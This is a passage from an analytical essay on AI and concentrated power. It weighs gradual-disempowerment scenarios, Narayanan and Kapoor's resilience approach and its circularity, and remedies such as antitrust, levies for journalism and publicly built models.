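Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in both Kasirzadeh's account and that of Kulveit and colleagues, every feedback loop makes matters worse, hardly anyone resists, and countries with very different institutions all end up in the same place. Both accounts explain how people might lose influence, but not why they would fail to fight for it while they still had some.

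Workers have often fought new technology. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Jedlička admits that the direct effects of both were often short-lived, but points out that the workers now under threat are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects the European Union to absorb job losses better than the United States because of its long tradition of protecting workers. The "social singularity" in the paper's title is the point at which people's expectation of overwhelming AI becomes strong enough to redirect AI development, possibly before such AI exists.

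Narayanan and Kapoor should agree with much of this, since Jedlička mainly criticizes the gradual scenarios for technological determinism, which they also reject. But if society's reaction decides the outcome, it can also make things worse. Jedlička notes that a government that suppresses an uprising may emerge stronger and delay change for decades, and accepts that people could still lose control of AI permanently.

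The critique is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider why people might not notice and stop the process. They argue that the same pressures would affect every institution people might use to stop it, and that police equipped with AI could predict unrest and shut it down early. A country that limited AI to protect its citizens' influence might also fall behind countries that didn't. This mechanism makes the loss global only if competition is strong enough to force every country down the same path. Norway and Saudi Arabia have sold oil in the same world market for half a century and still have very different governments.

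*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes another reason why people might not recover their influence. Officials who leave decisions to AI gradually lose the expertise to challenge it, and rebuilding that expertise competes for money with whatever crisis is in the news. In Sahoo's simulation, the loss becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with safeguards such as formal ways to contest decisions. The simulation models government after AGI, around 2049, so these figures are little evidence of how long the process would take in real institutions. Lost expertise is also a fairly weak barrier, so it better explains why influence would be hard to recover than why the loss would be permanent. A welfare office whose experienced clerks have retired can train new ones, at some expense, if voters or courts insist.

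Resistance depends on labour too. The screenwriters could pressure the studios because the studios needed scripts. Slow adoption helps because people keep their jobs, and therefore their ability to strike, for longer. But a strike is easiest to organise when many people lose something at once, which may never happen in a slow transition.

When strikes and elections fail, a government's survival can depend on whether its soldiers obey. Automated forces might never refuse an order, so replacing soldiers with them is the most plausible way a slow loss of influence could become permanent. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, so their reasons for expecting slow adoption and continued human control don't cover it.

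## Whether resilience can answer concentrated power

Narayanan and Kapoor base their policy advice on resilience, which they work out in most detail for cyberattacks and biological weapons, where nearly everyone except the attacker wants the defence to succeed. Resilience is harder to apply to concentrated power, because the people who benefit from that power often have a say in whether anyone repairs the damage.

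### Defences against an attack

In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor follow Marchant and Stevens in defining resilience as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". A resilient system may change considerably under a shock, but it keeps its core values and functions. Most of the work of building resilience happens before the harm occurs and limits the damage afterwards.

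In their reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan use the history of computer security as a model. When worms began to spread through networks and cause billions of dollars in damage, defenders paid outsiders to report flaws (a "bug bounty"), improved browsers and operating systems, tested software automatically and got better at distributing fixes. They did this without restricting access to computers or the internet. Kapoor and Narayanan want to extend this work to schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses. Friendly experts would use AI to attack these systems so that their owners could fix weaknesses before hostile attackers exploited them, and bug bounties would cover more than technology companies' products.

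A biological attack takes several steps, and Kapoor and Narayanan propose a defence at each. Suppliers would screen orders for synthetic DNA more carefully, and authorities would track access to dangerous materials. Researchers would use AI to judge how risky new compounds are. Trusted experts would try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find gaps in the other defences. These defences work equally well against an attacker who learned the method from a textbook.

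Suppose an attacker has to get past three checks, each of which stops half of all attempts. Only one attempt in eight succeeds, and if one check stops working, the figure rises to one in four. A defence that relies on a single perfect check stops nothing once that check fails. Kapoor and Narayanan criticise nonproliferation for this weakness. The arithmetic assumes that the checks fail independently, but a skilled attacker might know how to beat all three.

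### Inequality, monopoly and the press

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor admitted that they had presented resilience as an answer to potentially catastrophic risks and "should have been clearer" that it also matters for more diffuse ones. The original essay does begin to address diffuse risks. It lists three groups of "no regret" policies, which would help however AI turns out: protecting democratic foundations such as the free press and fair labour markets, building technical expertise and research, and preparing specific defences such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. A fourth group promotes competition, open model releases and multiple regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this group more cautiously, because it could make a superintelligence harder to control if they are wrong about the future of AI.

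Unemployment insurance comes closest to protecting people from inequality the way a backup generator protects a hospital from a power cut. It pays people who lose their jobs whether the cause is AI or a recession, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend strengthening such safety nets. But it replaces only part of a worker's income and doesn't restore the influence that came with the job.

Resilience against monopoly requires that customers be able to change suppliers. CERRE (2026), a European think tank on regulation, finds that a few mostly American firms appear to dominate frontier models, while the rest of the technology that AI depends on is more fragmented. It thinks AI could become a commodity, which would disperse private power, but says this isn't guaranteed and may depend partly on policy. The EU is trying to help through competition law and the Digital Markets Act, which restricts the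 largest online platforms. The AI Now Institute would probably reply that a customer who switches models may still be paying the same cloud company.

The Forum on Information and Democracy (2026) would treat a viable and varied press as public-interest infrastructure, which might justify licensing arrangements, levies and subsidies. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly suggest taxing AI companies to fund journalism and the arts, and say regulators could require AI companies to negotiate with publishers. A levy of 1% on $25 billion of revenue, roughly OpenAI's annualised figure in March 2026, would raise $250 million, enough to employ 2,500 reporters at $100,000 each. The levy would also give newspapers a financial interest in the growth of AI companies, and whoever distributed the money would gain power over the press. An independent body with a fixed formula could reduce that power but would do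 little about the newspapers' financial interest.

The definition of resilience also fits these harms badly. For Marchant and Stevens, a resilient system comes through a shock with much the same structure, but a market dominated by three companies can do that very well. Connected by Data's *AI and Resilience* (2024), notes from a policy workshop, uses a broader definition that includes improving over time and maintaining "the things we value". That is more useful here, but a company's owners and the staff it has dismissed may value different things.

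### The circularity objection

Resilience relies on institutions that, by Narayanan and Kapoor's own account, AI is likely to weaken. A levy for journalism, for example, needs a legislature to pass it, an agency to collect it, courts to enforce it against companies that sue, and reporters to notice if the money goes missing. Their list of systemic harms includes the decline of the free press, the erosion of social trust and democratic backsliding.

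Paul Ohm comes close to this objection in a mostly admiring review for Jotwell. Ohm thinks Narayanan and Kapoor rely too heavily on resilience and should say more about how AI will strengthen people who already have too much power. Ohm expects the political influence of a few technology "oligarchs" to make it hard to use AI for anything that does not increase their market share, control and revenue. Many experts who favour resilience also rely on institutions to provide it. Respondents to a 2026 survey, summarised in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Hundreds of global technology experts call for resilience infrastructure*, urge an "institutions-first" agenda, which is hard to begin where institutions are already weak.

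Institutions can escape this circle if they start strong enough or if AI damages them slowly enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country's institutions have a strength between 0 and 100. Each year they improve by 5% of their current strength, since strong institutions are better at reforming themselves, and AI wears away 4 points. Institutions that start at 90 gain 4.5 points and lose 4, so they slowly get stronger, while those that start at 70 gain only 3.5 and slowly decay. The tipping point is 80, where gains and losses are equal. If slower adoption halved the damage to 2 points a year, the tipping point would fall to 40 and the institutions at 70 would recover.

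Nobody can score real institutions like this, but the example shows why slow adoption helps Narayanan and Kapoor answer the objection. Institutions can repair themselves if the damage comes slowly enough, provided they start in reasonable condition.

### Why governments neglect resilience

In their reply to Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that "decades of accumulating veto points and creeping proceduralism" have hobbled the American federal government's capacity. A veto point is a stage at which somebody can block a decision, so each one adds another chance for a resilience measure to fail and makes action by the president alone more appealing. Kapoor and Narayanan had seen no concrete federal action even on measures that both sides of the AI debate support, such as transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. The best recent effort they could point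 to was a letter in which members of Congress urged better coordination on cyber-risks.

"AI as Normal Technology" cites the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley, who criticises government's "procedure fetish". He argues that agencies follow elaborate procedures to appear legitimate, but lose legitimacy anyway if they do their jobs badly.

Kapoor and Narayanan reply that normal policymaking has to be repaired anyway, for the sake of future technologies and of democracy in general. They add that if policymakers don't invest in resilience, events may force them into more burdensome and less effective restrictions. This is a good argument for attempting the repair, but it gives little reason to expect success. The argument also implies that the stakes for concentrated power are higher than the word "resilience" suggests, since failure would lead to the extraordinary government powers that Kapoor and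 Narayanan most want to avoid.

Removing veto points indiscriminately would make the state more capable, but also more dangerous in the wrong hands. The procedures that delay a hospital security programme can also delay a president who wants to punish a company. Anthropic relied on such procedures in its case against the Pentagon. A sensible reform might reduce the number of approvals an agency needs to buy security software but keep the right to notice and appeal for anyone the government acts against.

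Resilience work has other sources of money and motivation. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* announced that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience. Such grants could pay for much work on hospital security, but a foundation tied to a leading AI company is unlikely to fund antitrust cases against that company. RAND, an American policy research organisation, offers governments a more selfish reason to act. It describes national competition over AI as five races, including one to manage large-scale risk, and argues that skill at this may become critical to a country's success. That might persuade a government to protect its power grid, but it would do less to make the government limit its own power, since a state can be very good at preventing accidents and still spy on its citizens.

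### Whether AI could make government more capable

In *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Farrell and Shalizi examine whether AI could offer a way round weak government. They compare AI with markets and bureaucracies, which they call social technologies, meaning systematic ways of organising relations among people. All three work by simplifying. A price stands in for everything that went into making a product, and a census category stands in for the details of a person's life. Every simplification discards information, and losing that information can help one group at another's expense.

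Their example is the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago. Traders sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. The owners of grain elevators, who bought from farmers, could then mix good grain with poor until the mixture just qualified for a better grade. Farmers felt that somebody was stealing from them, but had trouble organising against a system that looked technical and whose unfairness was hard to explain.

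AI could help parts of government share information. Farrell and Shalizi think language models are extremely well suited to translating between the jargons of the armed services, which can cause serious failures when they differ. A model could also combine paper files from a Nebraska field office with statistics from Florida and Washington, which would make a slow harm easier to notice when the evidence is scattered across agencies.

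But statistical models trade accuracy in rare situations for accuracy in common ones. An official can use a strange case to rethink a policy, whereas software may misclassify it with high confidence. Models that summarise public comments are likewise good at finding what thousands of people say but bad at spotting the one person who describes a new problem. Resilience is meant for unforeseen harms, which are the ones an agency that relied on AI would be most likely to miss.

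AI also cannot decide what government should aim for. The War Production Board, which ran American industry during the Second World War, had to weigh military needs against civilian ones. Farrell and Shalizi argue that no calculation can settle such a trade-off, because it is a political choice.

These limits affect rulers too. Chinese officials have manipulated the statistics their superiors use to judge them, and they could also slant the documents that an AI model summarises. A state that suppresses open dissent has little data for teaching a model to predict unrest. Farrell and Shalizi make a "hesitant bet" that bureaucracies using AI will be harder to control than critics fear and supporters hope. That is mildly reassuring about dictatorship, but less reassuring about remedies for harm. People harmed by such a bureaucracy may be in the same position as the Chicago farmers, because a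 court can do little about a grievance that nobody can explain.

Farrell and Shalizi discuss markets only briefly. They expect established companies to use AI to increase their advantages, and they cite a 2026 article on legal services that Kapoor and Narayanan wrote with Justin Curl. They also note that power would be less centralised if small, cheap models could do much of the work of large ones.

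### Promoting diffusion and reforming institutions

Narayanan's slides for the World Bank advise governments to "promote diffusion, not innovation." This advice is in tension with the claim that AI's harms occur at deployment, because it encourages the stage at which those harms occur.

Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the benefits arise at that stage too. They call the choice between regulation and diffusion a "false tradeoff", because good rules can speed up adoption. Their example is the American ESIGN Act of 2000, which made electronic signatures legally valid and so helped people trust online transactions.

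The advice is easy to apply to electronic signatures but harder to apply where adoption is already too fast. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core of American critical infrastructure and that adoption is moving faster than the ability to guard against the risks. An electricity company that uses AI to detect intruders makes its grid more resilient, while one that gives unreliable AI control over the power supply makes its grid less resilient, yet both count as diffusion. Helping every employer in a country install software that monitors staff would count as diffusion too. To be useful as a response to concentrated power, the advice has to specify who should adopt AI and for what.

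Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan developed their position further on 10 November 2026, when they launched the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, or STABL. As Kapoor and colleagues describe it, the nonprofit starts from four theses:

- Advanced AI is a transformative general-purpose technology that could benefit society broadly.
- Human and organisational change will limit the pace of transformation more than progress in capabilities will.
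- Institutions provide stability in a turbulent period, but need serious reform to keep serving their purpose.
- Society needs many defences against AI's risks, of which alignment is only one, and resilience, now the most neglected, must become central.

STABL places other people on a chart according to whether they take AI's potential seriously and whether they take the bottlenecks seriously. Many AI executives take only the potential seriously. So do some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing the growth of capabilities. Others take only the bottlenecks seriously, treating existing organisations, professions and rules as fixed and insisting that AI fit around them. STABL tries to take both seriously.

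Drug development is their main example. Some technologists predict that superintelligence will rapidly cure nearly every disease, and a defender of existing institutions may reply that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues think this reply is correct but incomplete. They also want to ask whether testing could become faster, perhaps through computer simulation, and how regulators would have to change.

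This is the right question to ask about drug trials, because patients would gain from faster testing that was still safe. Other bottlenecks protect people who have little power. For example, a union contract that restricts automated scheduling slows AI down, and the union negotiated it for that purpose. In Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell writes that new technologies spread slowly partly because they involve "enormous political struggle" over which changes should happen and who should benefit. On this view, some of the bottlenecks that STABL wants to study are one side's gains in that struggle. STABL doesn't mention inequality or concentrated power in any of its four theses, though it plans to study disruption in labour markets. It could distinguish outdated rules from protective ones by asking who would lose if a rule disappeared.

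### Remedies aimed at power

Schneier and Sanders want structural reforms that address the source of the problem. They would strongly enforce antitrust law, tax profits adequately and redistribute the proceeds. They would also make companies pay the energy and environmental costs of AI, and extend corporations' fiduciary duty, the legal obligation to look after someone's interests, beyond their majority shareholders. They note that none of these reforms is specific to AI. In the talk *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, Ramzan Ali, a policy specialist at Vanderbilt University, accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis and reaches a similar conclusion. Ali argues that if AI is normal, policymakers can break it into components, identify the current problems with each and apply solutions that have already worked elsewhere.

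The reforms differ greatly in whom they would help. Antitrust would do little for the four doctors dismissed from Schneier and Sanders's imaginary medical practice, since competition already pushes practices to cut staff. A wider fiduciary duty might give the doctors and patients grounds to object, but it would be hard to enforce when the doctors' interests conflicted with the patients'. Taxes would recover some of the practice's savings after the doctors had lost their jobs.

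How much a tax recovers depends on where the money went. The insurance firm in the earlier example replaces $30 million of wages with $6 million of AI and increases its profit by $24 million. A 25% tax on the extra profit raises $6 million, a fifth of the lost wages. Even a 100% tax would leave $6 million of the lost wages unrecovered, because that money went to the AI supplier, which may be in another country. And if competition forces the firm to pass the savings on to customers, it has no extra profit to tax, so the government would need a broader tax, perhaps on consumption.

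Schneier and Sanders also favour AI built by public institutions. Their best example is Apertus, a model that Swiss research funding agencies, universities and supercomputing centres developed together. The developers trained it on existing public computers run on hydropower, used only data licensed for AI, and have no profit to maximise. A public model could limit private power without being the best in the world, much as open-weight models already do. But the medical practice's managers could use a public model to dismiss the same four doctors, and a government could use it to read citizens' messages.

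In his Jotwell review, Ohm finds the remedies in Narayanan and Kapoor's essays milder than their book would suggest. One reason may be the original essay's principle that governments should avoid restrictions on freedom that people can reasonably reject. Narayanan and Kapoor use it against licences for AI models. The owners of a dominant cloud company might well use it against a plan to break the company up, but their case would be weaker. Antitrust fits Narayanan and Kapoor's own criteria for an ordinary intervention well, because it usually responds to conduct that has already occurred, puts the burden on the company responsible and goes through the courts.

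| Remedy | Where the thesis stands | Whose power it mainly limits |
|---|---|---|
| Safety nets and redistribution | Supports | Employers and owners |
| Taxes on AI companies to fund journalism and the arts | Supports | AI companies |
| Open model releases and several regulators | Supports, with caution | Model builders and any single regulator |
| Antitrust cases against dominant companies | Permits, and its criteria favour them | Chip, cloud and distribution companies |
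| Publicly built models | Permits | Model builders |
| Wider fiduciary duties | Leaves open | Managers and majority shareholders |
| Limits on surveillance and automated policing | Leaves open | Governments |

The principle about reasonable objections could also decide the case in the last row. A government that reads everyone's messages to find a few suspects restricts the freedom of millions of people who have done nothing wrong, and most of them could reasonably object. Narayanan and Kapoor apply the principle to controls on AI models, but it is at least as strong an argument against using those models for mass surveillance.
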